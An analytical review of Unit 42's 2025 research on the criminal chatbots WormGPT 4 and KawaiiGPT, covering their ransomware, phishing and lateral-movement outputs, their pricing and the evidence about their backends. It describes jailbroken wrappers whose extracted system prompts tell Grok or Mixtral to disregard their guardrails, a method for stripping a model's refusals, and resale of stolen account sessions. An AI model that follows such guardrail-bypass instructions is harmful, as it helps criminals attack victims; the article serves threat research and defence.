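# Unit 42's research on malicious language models: WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT

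## What Unit 42 studied, and where the WormGPT name came from

Unit 42 is the threat research and incident response team of Palo Alto Networks, an American security company. On 25 November 2025 it published *The Dual-Use Dilemma of AI*, an article about two chatbots offered to criminals, WormGPT 4, which costs money, and KawaiiGPT, which is free. (The Japanese edition, Unit 42's *AIのデュアルユースのジレンマ* (2025), has that date, which was a Tuesday, and CyberScoop's *Underground AI models promise to be hackers ‘cyber pentesting waifu’* reports that the English edition came out on Tuesday.) Unit 42 argues that such tools have removed much of the need for technical skill in cybercrime and cut the time it takes to prepare an attack from hours or days to minutes. It calls the result "a new baseline for digital risk". Palo Alto Networks advertises its incident response and AI security assessment services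 alongside the findings, so it gains if readers take the threat seriously.

### The terms

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from large amounts of text to write prose and code in answer to a request, or prompt. Some developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, keep their main models on their own servers, and customers use them through a website or a programming interface. Others release open-weight models, publishing the parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Hugging Face, a popular public library of such models, held more than 700,000 LLMs by June 2024, according to *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025).

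Guardrails are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual layers: a usage policy, training with human feedback and adversarial testing, and a separate filter that checks the model's output. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its guardrails. Jailbreaks tend not to last. *Hype vs. Reality*, Sancho and Ciancaglini's study of criminal forums for the security company Trend Micro, describes how OpenAI repeatedly disables jailbreaks and forum members write new ones.

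Fine-tuning changes a model itself by training it further on chosen data. This takes data and computing power, while writing a prompt is almost free, and most of the criminal services in the *Malla* study used prompts instead. Many were wrappers, products that pass requests to someone else's model, usually with added instructions. Buyers see the seller's brand and may never learn which model produces the answers (the backend model).

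Business email compromise is email fraud in which the sender poses as an executive or supplier to obtain money or data. Researchers often test chatbots on it because it depends on plausible writing. Cybercrime-as-a-service is the sale or rental of criminal tools and support to people who could not build the tools themselves. Subscriptions to malicious chatbots are a newer form of this business.

"Dual use" is a phrase from nuclear physics and biotechnology, where the same knowledge serves peaceful and hostile ends. Unit 42 applies it to LLMs' ability to write and code fluently. Andy Piazza, Unit 42's senior director of threat intelligence, gave CyberScoop an older parallel in Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, which security professionals built and criminals also adopted. KawaiiGPT's web page advertises it for "pentesting", or penetration testing, in which a professional attacks a client's systems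 with permission.

### What counts as a malicious LLM

Unit 42 defines malicious LLMs as models "built or adapted specifically for offensive purposes", whose makers deliberately left out or removed ethical constraints and safety filters during original training or fine-tuning. Their sellers also advertise criminal functions, such as writing phishing emails, writing malware that keeps changing its form, and gathering information on targets. Unit 42 distinguishes these models from jailbroken public ones, where the constraints remain in the model and a prompt gets around them. It writes that the tools on sale are "in some cases" more than jailbroken public models.

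Users can't easily tell from a chat window which of the two they are talking to, and Unit 42 did not settle the question for either product. The developers of WormGPT 4 neither confirm nor deny that they have their own model. KawaiiGPT's maker says the tool is custom-built, a claim Unit 42 repeats with the words "whether true or not". So neither product has been shown to meet the definition Unit 42 applies to both. Later coverage tends to omit this uncertainty. SecurityWeek's *WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT*, for example, introduces the pair as "dark LLMs", designed for malicious purposes and without any of the guardrails of legitimate services.

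The *Malla* study avoids the difficulty by classifying the service instead of the model. "Malla" is short for "malicious LLM applications" and covers any LLM product offered for criminal ends. Lin and colleagues investigate separately, case by case, what runs behind each product. The security industry and the press use "malicious LLM" about as loosely, for whatever sellers market as one.

The company behind a wrapper's backend model can shut the wrapper down by withdrawing the model, but nobody can recall an open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it. When OpenAI retired two of its older models on 4 January 2024, three of the services that Lin and colleagues were following (WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT) stopped working.

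### The WormGPT of 2023

The WormGPT name goes back to Hack Forums, a large English-language site where people trade hacking tools. A user called "Last" announced the project there in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Simonovich (2025), in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, a study for the network security company Cato Networks, says work began in February. Abnormal Security's *What Happened to WormGPT and What Are Cybercriminals Using Now?* (2024) and SOCRadar's *WormGPT* (2026) both date the launch post to 28 June. Unit 42 dates the launch to July. Its Japanese edition links that date to a news story published that month on The Hacker News, so July seems to be when WormGPT was publicized, not when it launched.

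The publicity around WormGPT began with the email security company SlashNext. Daniel Kelley, a reformed black-hat hacker who worked with its researchers, obtained access to WormGPT and asked it for an email that would press an account manager into paying a fraudulent invoice. In Security Boulevard's *WormGPT* (2023), a republication of the SlashNext post, Kelley calls the result "remarkably persuasive" and "strategically cunning". Kelley judged this single email by eye and did not compare it with what ChatGPT or a practised fraudster would have written. Some later readers were unimpressed, including one who commented that it had "pretty much all the red flags" of a phishing email. More than 100 news sites nevertheless went on to cover WormGPT.

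The creator of the original WormGPT said it was built on GPT-J 6B, an open-weight model with six billion parameters that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021. He also claimed to have trained it further on data with an emphasis on malware, but his word is the only evidence. Kelley wrote "allegedly" and noted that the creator kept the datasets secret, and Sancho and Ciancaglini do not know what data went into any fine-tuning. Unit 42 also presents the training as his claim, but then adds that it "ensured" the absence of guardrails, which does not follow. A model may never refuse simply because nobody trained it to, and GPT-J came out before developers routinely trained chat models to refuse, so it had no such training to undo. *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, by Lin and colleagues, even counts Mistral-7B-v0.1, a mainstream model with more than 19 million downloads, as uncensored because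 it has no moderation mechanisms.

WormGPT's creator, "Last", also made no great claims for it, at least to journalists. Krebs on Security (2023), investigative reporter Brian Krebs's site, traced "Last" to Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, and interviewed him. Morais said WormGPT "has no difference from any other uncensored AI", or from ChatGPT with a jailbreak, and that its advantage was a big dataset.

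Sancho and Ciancaglini nonetheless concluded that WormGPT was "most likely" the only real custom LLM discussed on Hack Forums. At a conference in May 2024, Trend Micro said it had still found only one criminal LLM (SecurityWeek, 2024). By that November, Abnormal Security was making the same claim without the "most likely". The qualifier is still warranted, because no independent examination of WormGPT's backend has come to light. Lin and colleagues paid for access to WormGPT for the *Malla* study but never received it, so they could not inspect the backend. They found several other people on the forums with the same complaint.

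Accounts of the price differ too. Simonovich and SOCRadar give roughly €60 to €100 a month. Sancho and Ciancaglini found prices of €100 a month, €550 a year, or €5,000 for a private installation. Krebs reported licences costing €500 to €5,000, which probably reflects the yearly and private rates. Morais put the number of paying customers at about 200.

By the time that interview appeared, on 8 August 2023, WormGPT was no longer "without limits". Morais told Krebs that it now blocked several subjects, including ransomware and financial crime, and that he was working on blocking business email compromise too. The sales channel had begun using the line "We are uncensored, not blackhat!" Only days earlier, "Last" had assured a forum member that the tool would write malware most antivirus programs would miss. Sales stopped the day the interview came out, and the closing message gave media exposure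 as the reason. Simonovich attributes this to a wish for anonymity and a fear of the law, which is plausible, though Morais had told Krebs "I'm an open book".

The closure was also less clear-cut than most accounts suggest. In the *Malla* study, Lin and colleagues traced two cryptocurrency addresses that they tied to WormGPT and found that money kept arriving until 12 September, five weeks after the announcement. A WormGPT storefront was still online in June 2024. Either sales continued after the announced closure, or somebody else was already collecting money under the name.

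### A name without an owner

On 9 August 2023, the day after the shutdown, a seller on another forum, BreachForums, advertised Evil-GPT as an alternative to WormGPT for ten dollars. A forum member who tried it reported that it needed an OpenAI key, the credential that gives a program access to OpenAI's models, so Sancho and Ciancaglini classified it as a wrapper. Lin and colleagues confirmed this from the source code, which sent requests to Davinci-003, a model OpenAI retired the following January. WormGPT's first replacement therefore lacked its selling point, independence from OpenAI. Sancho and Ciancaglini still thought Evil-GPT might be a bargain for someone with a working jailbreak and a key that couldn't be traced to them.

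Other sellers had released similar tools before the closure. FraudGPT was on the market by late July, and EscapeGPT and WolfGPT came out around the same time. When customers asked for help with a crime, some of the imitators returned ChatGPT's standard refusal, which revealed that they ran on ChatGPT. Abnormal Security found forum members warning one another that these "new" models were jailbroken ChatGPT with a different interface.

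The WormGPT name outlasted all of these products. Listings for a "WormGPT 3.0" circulated in 2024, and Simonovich traced two further variants, from October 2024 and February 2025, to models made by legitimate companies. By June 2025, CyberScoop was using "WormGPTs" as a name for a type of product. A year later, *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), by the security company Rapid7, described the name as a generic trademark for unrestricted AI and asserted that the modern variants share no code with the original. Rapid7 published no code comparison to support this, but Simonovich's findings also suggest it.

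WormGPT 4 belongs to this later history. It is called just "WormGPT" on its website and "WormGPT 4" on its Telegram channel. Unit 42 uses the longer name to distinguish it from other sites called WormGPT. Unit 42 offers no evidence of any link between "Last" and the people who began advertising WormGPT 4 in September 2025, although the number suggests a fourth release by the same people. Some descriptions of the product also imply continuity. CyberScoop describes it as a newer version of the 2023 tool, and Unit 42 writes of a "resurgence" and of an evolution from "simple jailbroken models". That last phrase is hard to reconcile with Unit 42's own account of the original as a fine-tuned GPT-J.

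The label on such a product is a poor guide to its contents, so the useful evidence comes from people who investigated further. Unit 42, like SlashNext in 2023 and SOCRadar in 2026, tested tools directly by buying or downloading them, typing in requests and examining the answers. Such a test shows how one product responded to one tester, but not whether any criminal found it useful. Trend Micro, Abnormal Security and Rapid7 relied more on reading forums and Telegram channels for prices, advertisements and complaints. Their research covers far more products, but much of their material comes from sellers, who have good reason to exaggerate.

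Academic groups have tried to measure malicious and uncensored models systematically. For the *Malla* study, Lin and colleagues gathered 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums, dating from November 2022 to October 2023. Only 25 of the listings advertised malicious LLM services. They covered 14 services, and the researchers obtained nine of them. They also added 198 free projects from two public hosting platforms. For *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin and colleagues mapped how 17,104 models on Hugging Face descend from one another and from known datasets. They labelled 11,598 of the models uncensored, and a random check of 84 found no errors. That total includes ordinary models like Mistral's, so it measures how much unguarded capability is available and is little evidence on its own of who intends harm. Uncensored models also don't always comply with unsafe requests.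 *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) cites an earlier survey by Sokhansanj of 8,608 such models, which complied with 74.1% of them.

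## What the two chatbots produced when researchers tested them

Unit 42 reports six outputs, two from WormGPT 4 and four from KawaiiGPT, with a screenshot of each. Most of the requests were for parts of a ransomware attack, in which malware encrypts a victim's files and the attacker demands money to unlock them.

| Chatbot | Request | What came back | Unit 42's description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
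| WormGPT 4 | Script to encrypt PDF files on a Windows computer | Encryption script with optional data theft | "Functional"; "rudimentary" in a caption |
| WormGPT 4 | Ransom note | Threat with a 72-hour deadline, after which the price doubles | Designed to maximize fear and compliance |
| KawaiiGPT | Email from a fake bank | Warning with a link for "verifying" an account | "Professional-looking" |
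| KawaiiGPT | Script for moving to another machine on a network | Script that logs in to a second Linux machine and controls it remotely | "Functional blueprint"; "rudimentary" in a caption |
| KawaiiGPT | Script for stealing stored emails | Script that finds saved emails on a Windows computer and sends them to the attacker | "Functional blueprint"; also "simple and rudimentary" |
| KawaiiGPT | Ransom note | Threat with a 72-hour deadline and instructions for paying in bitcoin | "Threatening" |

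### WormGPT 4

The encryption script is the most substantial of the six. It uses PowerShell, a scripting language that comes with Windows, and AES-256, a very strong standard form of encryption. By default, it searches the entire main drive for PDFs. An optional part sends data out through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Unit 42 takes this option as a sign that WormGPT 4 is meant for "semi-professional, profit-driven" crime, but the option may only reflect how people write about ransomware. *The Infinite Mutation Engine?* (2026), a study of LLM-written attack code, lists data theft alongside encryption in the standard life cycle of modern ransomware. A model that had learned from such descriptions would probably include both.

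The ransom notes that WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT generated both include the phrase "military-grade encryption" and a 72-hour deadline. Unit 42 doesn't comment on the resemblance. The most likely explanation is that both products reused stock phrases from the many ransom notes online. Any general-purpose model could have learned the same phrases.

Unit 42 makes its largest claims about WormGPT 4's writing. It says the tool can convincingly impersonate a chief executive or a trusted supplier, and that its messages are far more likely to get past email filters and human readers. Unit 42 doesn't show any such message or report testing one on a filter or a reader. *Hacking as a Prompt*, an Information Security Media Group news article based on the research, goes further and says the output gets past both filters and readers "at rates exceeding traditional attacks", but it doesn't give the rates.

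Unit 42 also didn't ask either chatbot for the polymorphic (form-changing) malware that sellers advertise. A single script can't demonstrate polymorphism, because a tester needs at least two versions to compare. In *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, researchers had models write the parts of a data-stealing program, using prompts that either didn't mention variety or told the models to change the implementation. Unit 42 could have given WormGPT 4 a similar prompt.

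### KawaiiGPT

Unit 42 often set up KawaiiGPT in less than five minutes, the only duration it reports from its own testing. It describes the outputs as arriving "instantly" or "quickly". Information Security Media Group reports that sellers advertise ransomware code in 30 seconds and a script to move through a network in under a minute.

The bank email has the subject line "Urgent: Verify Your Account Information" and leads to pages asking for card details and a date of birth. Unit 42 calls it spear phishing, which means phishing tailored to a particular target, but doesn't mention any personal details in the email. The address in the sample link contains the word "fake", so a criminal would have to replace it with a plausible one and set up a working site there. Unit 42 doesn't show that KawaiiGPT wrote the site.

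Lateral movement means moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network. KawaiiGPT's script for this logs in as a legitimate user, so the attacker must already have a working login for the second machine. The script opens a connection through which the attacker can type commands, but the attacker has to know which ones to use. Unit 42 lists what could follow, such as gaining higher privileges or installing a backdoor, but the script doesn't do those things. System administrators make the same kind of connection every day with free, standard tools, and Unit 42 concedes that the script adds nothing "hugely novel", though it would save a beginner from learning how the connection works.

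Andy Piazza of Unit 42 told CyberScoop that users of these tools don't need to know the term "lateral movement", because they can ask in plain words how to find other systems on a network. That would help beginners a lot. But the request in Unit 42's published example used the term, so it doesn't show whether plain words are enough.

Unit 42 calls the email-stealing script "stealthy" because its traffic blends in with ordinary traffic. It also says a novice could easily add features to evade simple data-loss filters, which implies that the script lacked such features. Unit 42 doesn't report testing the script against any monitoring system.

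Unit 42 bases its broadest conclusion about KawaiiGPT on the ransom note the chatbot wrote. The note explains how to buy bitcoin and where to send it, which Unit 42 says lets novices "deploy a complete ransomware operation". But Unit 42 reports no encryption script from KawaiiGPT, so the published evidence doesn't show that novices could use it to lock a victim's files.

### What an attacker would still have to do

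*Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) describes a ransomware attack that an LLM carried out in a sealed test environment. The attack had seven phases: probe, scan, target, extract, decide, encrypt and note. Some phases took several attempts because the model's code varied or failed checks. WormGPT 4's script covers the scan and the encryption, and its optional part covers some of the extraction. The script chooses targets crudely, taking every PDF on the drive by default. Both chatbots can write the ransom note.

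All seven phases begin after the attacker's program is running on the victim's system. Unit 42 acknowledges this gap when it says that KawaiiGPT leaves the user free "to focus solely on breaching the target system". The word "solely" makes the breach sound minor, but the attack depends on it. KawaiiGPT's bank email wouldn't help much with the breach, because it collects card details, which are useful for fraud but don't give access to a company's network.

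*The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* reports TrendAI's hands-on test of Xanthorox, another chatbot with a criminal reputation, which did poorly on this step. It had no information about the fairly recent software vulnerabilities the testers asked about, the kind of flaws attackers often use to get in. It couldn't search the internet for information on a target, and it had no stolen passwords to offer. It was much better at writing code. TrendAI found the code readable and well commented, and says that it did what the testers asked. But the testers had specified technical details that a beginner wouldn't know to request, so the result depended partly on their skill.

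The attacker must also work out how to avoid detection. According to CyberScoop, Palo Alto Networks found in internal tests that most LLM-written malware is easy to detect, though the article doesn't say whether the tests included scripts from these two chatbots. Piazza told Information Security Media Group that generative AI is "a complicated copy/paste capability", so its code resembles known samples that security products already recognize. This may well be true of the simple scripts in Unit 42's article, but it is too sweeping a claim about AI in general. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes VoidLink, a modular and professionally engineered malware framework that one developer built with a commercial AI coding tool. Analysts at first thought a coordinated team had built it, and they learned how it was made only because of a security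 lapse. Criminals can therefore get more from AI than the output of WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT suggests.

AES uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt a file. A ransomware operator has to keep that key from the victim, who could otherwise recover the files without paying, but must also avoid losing it, or the files can't be recovered even if the victim pays. Unit 42 doesn't say how WormGPT 4's script handles its key. Key handling matters more than the strength of the encryption, which the script gets from a public standard.

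To collect the money, an attacker needs not only a note with payment instructions but also a bitcoin wallet, a way to match each payment to the right victim, and a way to spend the proceeds without being traced. In a later study of malware samples linked to AI, Unit 42 found that the largest category was proof-of-concept code, written to demonstrate a technique. This category included ransomware with a payment address from which nobody could recover the money.

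Somebody would also have to combine the scripts. The encryption script is for Windows and comes from one product, while the lateral movement script is for Linux and comes from the other. *The Infinite Mutation Engine?* treats joining the parts into one working program as a separate stage, after finding files, encrypting them and sending them out. Unit 42 wrote about quickly generating "a full attack chain", but it tested the parts separately.

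### How Unit 42 judged the code

A rudimentary script can still be functional if it does one simple job properly, but Unit 42 never says it ran any of the scripts. It says the email-stealing script has "immediate functionality" in the sense that it loads the components it needs and defines the steps for finding, packaging and sending the files, which a reader can check without running it. WormGPT 4's own script was also described as "fully functional" in the chatbot's reply, but that description isn't evidence that it works.

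Outsiders can't judge the quality of KawaiiGPT's two scripts from the article, because the screenshots show only how they begin. Withholding the rest is reasonable because it keeps the code from criminals, but it leaves Unit 42's description as the only evidence of quality. Press coverage then dropped some of the caution. Techzine's *Malicious LLMs lower the threshold for cybercrime* calls WormGPT 4's PowerShell scripts "ready-to-use" and says a request yields "working code within seconds", but omits the word "rudimentary".

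The published answers show that both chatbots complied with plainly criminal requests, whether or not the code works. They don't show how often the chatbots comply, because Unit 42 doesn't say how many requests it made, how many the chatbots refused, or whether the published answers were typical or the best of several. Unit 42 also didn't put the same requests to a mainstream chatbot or a free open-weight model, so the article doesn't show whether WormGPT 4 subscribers get anything they couldn't get elsewhere for free.

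### SOCRadar's purchase

In April 2026, SOCRadar published its own test of a product sold under the WormGPT name on a public website. The company paid in cryptocurrency and received access through a Telegram bot within an hour. SOCRadar doesn't identify the product as WormGPT 4, and it may be a different one, since many sellers use the name.

The testers first asked for malware without specifying a type. The bot chose a keylogger, which records what a victim types, and wrote a script that SOCRadar says "can easily be found on the web". It then produced a version for Apple's macOS. When asked for a phishing page, it imitated Google's sign-in screen but could send only the code, because Telegram couldn't display the page. Finally, the testers asked for ransomware to encrypt the files on a Windows desktop. SOCRadar answered "Hardly" to whether this worked, but thought the attempt was decent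 and possibly useful as a starting point. It judged the whole experience "mediocre at best", with some potential for harm.

SOCRadar's test was also informal. The company describes it as "a couple of queries" and doesn't explain what was wrong with the ransomware. The test is still more informative than Unit 42's on one point, because it reports a failure. Both companies asked for Windows ransomware but reached different verdicts. The products may differ in quality, or SOCRadar may have applied a stricter standard, but neither company describes its checks well enough to tell.

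### Studies that ran the code

*AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (2026) shows how to replace such verdicts with measurements. The study compared what LLM-written scripts and the corresponding real malware did when run in separate virtual machines, which are simulated computers that can be monitored safely. WormGPT 4's script, also in PowerShell, would suit this kind of test. The test wouldn't show whether the script could get past security software, though, because the study switched that software off and assumed the attacker already had access.

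Code that looks right often fails when run. Netskope's *The Future of Malware is LLM-powered* found that LLMs could write the code malware uses to detect virtual machines and hide from analysts, but that the scripts worked too rarely to be practical.

SOCRadar calls its phishing page functional and says that it contained code for harvesting passwords, but doesn't report entering a test password to see whether the page captured it. *PhishGen* (Ji, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these experiments, had 14 models imitate the login pages of Amazon, Facebook, PayPal and Wells Fargo, then submitted invented credentials and checked whether the server saved them. Of 28,121 pages that displayed properly, only 38.7% worked. The most common failure was a page that accepted the details and responded normally but saved nothing, which is easy to miss by looking. The pages weren't very convincing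 either. Participants who compared a sample of them with the real sites rated their similarity at 2.02 out of 5 on average.

Ji and colleagues also tested 64 phishing kits, the ready-made packages that criminals already use, and found that 57.8% worked. The true rate is probably higher, because the researchers couldn't verify 13 of the 64, which had only a placeholder where the criminal's address for stolen data should go. Excluding those 13, about 73% worked.

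The four uncensored models in the experiment almost never refused a request, but their success rates for a given brand rarely exceeded 45.4%. GPT 4.1, a mainstream OpenAI model, refused slightly more often, even after the researchers reworded requests to get past its guardrails, but 89.7% of its pages worked when it did comply. A seller who promises "no limits" is therefore only describing how the model handles refusals, and the quality of the phishing page depends much more on which model the seller uses.

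## How the tools are sold, and which models run behind them

When Unit 42 examined WormGPT 4's website in 2025, access cost $50 for a month, $110 for three months, $175 for a year or $220 for life. The original WormGPT had cost €550 a year. WormGPT 4's developers won't say which model customers are paying for.

The lifetime price is odd for a service that also promises unlimited use. Every answer costs the seller money, either in fees to the company that hosts the model or in computing power, so a heavy user on the lifetime plan would eventually cost more than they had paid. The offer makes more sense if the seller pays almost nothing for the answers or doesn't expect the product to last. Unit 42 does not question the price list and describes it as part of "a clear commercial strategy".

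The sellers also offer the full source code. If WormGPT 4 is a wrapper, the code would be useless without access to someone else's model. If it has its own model, a buyer would also need the model's parameters, and Unit 42 doesn't say whether the offer includes them. The code would probably reveal whether WormGPT 4 is a wrapper, as Evil-GPT's code did for that tool, but Unit 42 doesn't report buying it.

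### Sales channels and user counts

WormGPT 4's sellers began advertising it around 27 September 2025 on the messaging service Telegram and on underground forums such as DarknetArmy. Users can access the chatbot through the sellers' Telegram channel or their website, which advertises a free trial. KawaiiGPT was discovered in July 2025 and had reached version 2.5 by the time Unit 42 wrote about it. Its creator distributes it for free on GitHub, a public site where programmers share code, so users don't need to visit a criminal forum to get it.

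Unit 42 counted 571 subscribers on WormGPT 4's Telegram channel and calls them evidence of "a dedicated and active user base". A subscriber count can't show that, because people can follow the channel without buying anything. The 571 presumably include security researchers, rival sellers and curious onlookers. The count may also miss buyers who used only the website.

KawaiiGPT's creator reported more than 500 registered users, with several hundred active each week. Nobody outside the project has checked these user counts. Even if they are right, a registered user might be a student, a professional penetration tester or someone who was curious. The tool's Telegram channel had 180 members in early November, and the only exchange from it that Unit 42 shows is a demonstration by the creator. CyberScoop wrote that "around 500 developers" update and tweak KawaiiGPT, which looks like a misreading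 of the registered-user figure.

Unit 42 concludes that its analysis of the two products "confirms that attackers are actively using malicious LLMs", but it doesn't connect either product to a victim or an incident. The user counts can't establish such a connection, and they are also small. An earlier chatbot sold under the WormGPT name had a Telegram channel with about 7,500 members, thirteen times as many as WormGPT 4's.

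### Identifying the backend models

Simonovich traced that chatbot and one other to their backend models. A BreachForums user called xzin0vich had advertised the first in October 2024, and a user called keanu the second in February 2025. Both worked through Telegram and, when Simonovich asked, wrote a phishing email and a script for collecting Windows 11 login details. Simonovich then extracted each chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before the user types anything.

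Keanu's chatbot, sold as having no restrictions, was a wrapper around Grok, xAI's model. Its system prompt contained a character for it to play and an instruction to disregard Grok's guardrails. A few days later Simonovich extracted a new version of the prompt, in which keanu had tried to stop the chatbot from revealing its instructions.

The system prompt of xzin0vich's chatbot instructed it not to answer as "the standard Mixtral model". Mixtral is an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. The chatbot also gave technical details that fit Mixtral, such as the number of "experts" (separate parts of the network) that process each fragment of text. The instruction is much better evidence than these details, because the operator wrote it and had no obvious reason to mislead the chatbot about which model it was. A model can't inspect its own design, so the details may repeat something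 from its training data.

CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* reports that neither xAI nor Mistral AI responded to requests for comment, so the companies haven't confirmed the findings from their own records. Simonovich thinks xzin0vich probably fine-tuned Mixtral on criminal material, but SOCRadar, summarizing the same research, says that neither product involved new training data. A system prompt can't settle this disagreement because it shows the operator's instructions, not how the model was trained.

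In August 2026, Todd described a similar case in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*. The operators of Kriminal, a subscription chatbot, market it to criminals with the promise of "no filters, no guardrails". The security company ThreatDown found that Kriminal was reselling jailbroken access to Grok. The operators barely hide the service, which appears in Google's search results and has a public price page with five tiers.

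These cases make it more likely, but don't prove, that WormGPT 4 is also a wrapper. They may not be typical, because researchers can most easily identify the products that protect their instructions badly.

There is less evidence about which model runs behind KawaiiGPT. CyberScoop calls it "likely a copy" of an open-source or older commercial model, but doesn't explain why. Some online sources claim that it passes requests to DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi-K2, three models from well-known developers, but no security company or research group appears to have confirmed this.

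Some details in Unit 42's article suggest a wrapper, although Unit 42 doesn't draw that conclusion. Setup takes five minutes, but a capable model's parameters usually take up many gigabytes and need powerful hardware, so the answers probably came from a model on somebody else's computer. The creator's weekly report to users also summarizes operating expenses, and a free program running entirely on its users' machines would have few. The same report mentions current work involving "Grok / Claude", which are both commercial models.

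A free wrapper can offer answers from commercial models without its users or its creator paying for them. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 513 open-source projects that let other programs use the free access AI companies offer through their own websites and apps. Just over half of the projects used at least one of the DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen and ChatGPT websites. However, 93% of the projects date from 2026, after KawaiiGPT's release, so they are a poor guide to how its creator built it.

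### The market since Unit 42's article

Advertising for criminal AI tools increased sharply over the following winter. CSO Online (2026) reported that the anti-ransomware company Halcyon found 38 posts about AI tools in December 2025 and 1,486 in February 2026 across the Telegram channels, 20 dark web forums and five underground markets it monitored. The number of products or buyers may have grown much more slowly, because one seller can post the same advertisement repeatedly and the count also covers tools for identity fraud. Halcyon also found several operators using the WormGPT name, some of whom took payment and delivered nothing.

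Some buyers who did get a chatbot may have had their data leaked. On 10 February 2026, a BreachForums user posted what they claimed was the complete customer database of wormgpt.ai, a public website that sold access under the WormGPT name. According to SOCRadar's *Alleged Discord Exploit Sale & WormGPT Database Leak Detected*, the poster said the database held records of more than 19,000 users, including email addresses, payment data and subscription details, and shared a screenshot as evidence. SOCRadar called the leak "alleged" at the time. In its April article on WormGPT, SOCRadar first attributes the claim to the poster but then treats the leak as established, without describing any check of the records.

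If the database is genuine, it could be more informative than a Telegram subscriber count, because payment records would show how many of the 19,000 had bought anything. But nobody has shown that wormgpt.ai sold WormGPT 4. SOCRadar doesn't connect the two, and it found no verifiable link between the site and the original WormGPT's developer. A shared name or price list would prove little, since any seller can copy both. SOCRadar thinks sites like this are probably either wrappers or scams.

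It's also unclear whether WormGPT 4 or KawaiiGPT still operates, as no security company seems to have published a later check on either. The closest evidence is a test purchase that SOCRadar described in April 2026. The seller offered more than one version, including a "v3" with fewer features, which suggests there was a version 4, but SOCRadar doesn't say which version it bought. The purchase wasn't fully automated, and after some persistence the testers reached a person with poor English who sent them the payment code.

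Newer competitors charge less than WormGPT 4. *Weaponized AI*, published by the security company Trellix in August 2026, describes MessiahGPT, a chatbot advertised on BreachForums with its own website and Telegram community. MessiahGPT gives new users 50 free queries without registration, then charges from $8 a month, less than a sixth of WormGPT 4's monthly price. Customers pay in cryptocurrency and aren't asked to prove their identity.

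MessiahGPT's operator says more about the model than WormGPT 4's developers do. The operator claims to have trained it from scratch on unfiltered material, including leaked documents and dark web archives, without teaching it any notion of harm. Trellix says it can't verify the technical claims, but it also states flatly that MessiahGPT is "not a jailbreak prompt applied to an existing commercial model". The $8 subscription price is a reason to doubt that the model was trained from scratch, because training a capable LLM that way takes so much computing power that a great many subscriptions would be needed to pay for it. The operator's comparison with ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral-Large doesn't help much in judging the claim, because it emphasizes which requests those models refuse, not how well they handle the ones they accept.

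Researchers at Accenture and Google Cloud also found an advertisement for MessiahGPT on an English-language forum in July 2026, and discussed the tool at the Black Hat security conference. Cybersecurity Dive reports that hackers "used" the tool, but the only evidence it describes is the advertisement. Another subscription service, Luciferus, was on sale on a hacking forum by September. Markovic (2026) reports in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* that the security company Sophos found it could generate malware.

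Other criminals trade in access to the mainstream models. Trellix found a buyer on the Exploit forum who wanted unlimited quantities of Claude session cookies, the small files that keep a browser logged in to an account. The buyer paid up to $2 for a Pro account and up to $35 for one on the most expensive plan. Trellix thinks the cookies are almost certainly stolen. It also found a service called CheapAI that offers access to commercial models at 65% below the official price and promises to add no filters of its own. The models' built-in guardrails would still apply, so customers apparently think they can work within or around them. Cheap access would also suit anyone running a wrapper, and could make a lifetime subscription less risky for the seller.

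### Unit 42's recommendations

Unit 42 ends its article with recommendations for developers, governments and researchers. It wants developers to train models to resist misuse and to test them with attacks before public release. It says KawaiiGPT "proves" that open-source availability must come with built-in safety mechanisms. That would follow only if KawaiiGPT ran on an open-weight model whose developer had left them out, and Unit 42 never established which model it runs on. The public code on GitHub is for the tool, and the model behind it could be closed.

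If KawaiiGPT runs on a hosted commercial model, the company hosting that model can also act after release, in addition to testing beforehand. It can look for signs of resale and close the accounts involved, which would break the tool for everyone who had downloaded it. Three criminal services stopped working because OpenAI retired old models in 2024.

However, a cut-off may not last, and the provider would then have to keep finding the same seller. Of the 62 services whose terms Hou and colleagues could examine, 58 already prohibited at least one of the practices that the repackaging projects relied on, and the projects existed anyway. About a fifth of the routes they traced could choose or switch between accounts, so closing one account wouldn't necessarily stop the tool. Stolen sessions are even harder to stop, because the requests appear to come from a real customer.

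Someone who runs a downloaded open-weight model has no account that the developer could close. It isn't known whether xzin0vich rented access to Mixtral or ran a copy, but if it was a copy, Mistral AI had no way to switch it off. APEX AI, an attack-planning tool, was advertised by its seller as software for buyers to run themselves. Trellix notes that this leaves no provider able to ban users or see what they ask.

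Removing uncensored models from public libraries would also come too late for many of them. Lin and colleagues found 25 that people had downloaded more than a million times each, and a third of those they identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other platforms. Licences haven't prevented misuse either. At least a quarter of the open-source uncensored models behind the web applications in their study were being used in breach of their licences.

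Better safety training would still help with future open-weight models, mainly against people who use them unmodified. It would do less against people willing to alter a model, since Lin and colleagues describe a technique that uses little compute and no further training to remove a finished model's ability to refuse. Running a model privately takes more effort than opening a Telegram chat, which may be why people pay for wrappers. But experienced forum members already give newcomers detailed instructions and scripts for building their own substitutes for WormGPT.

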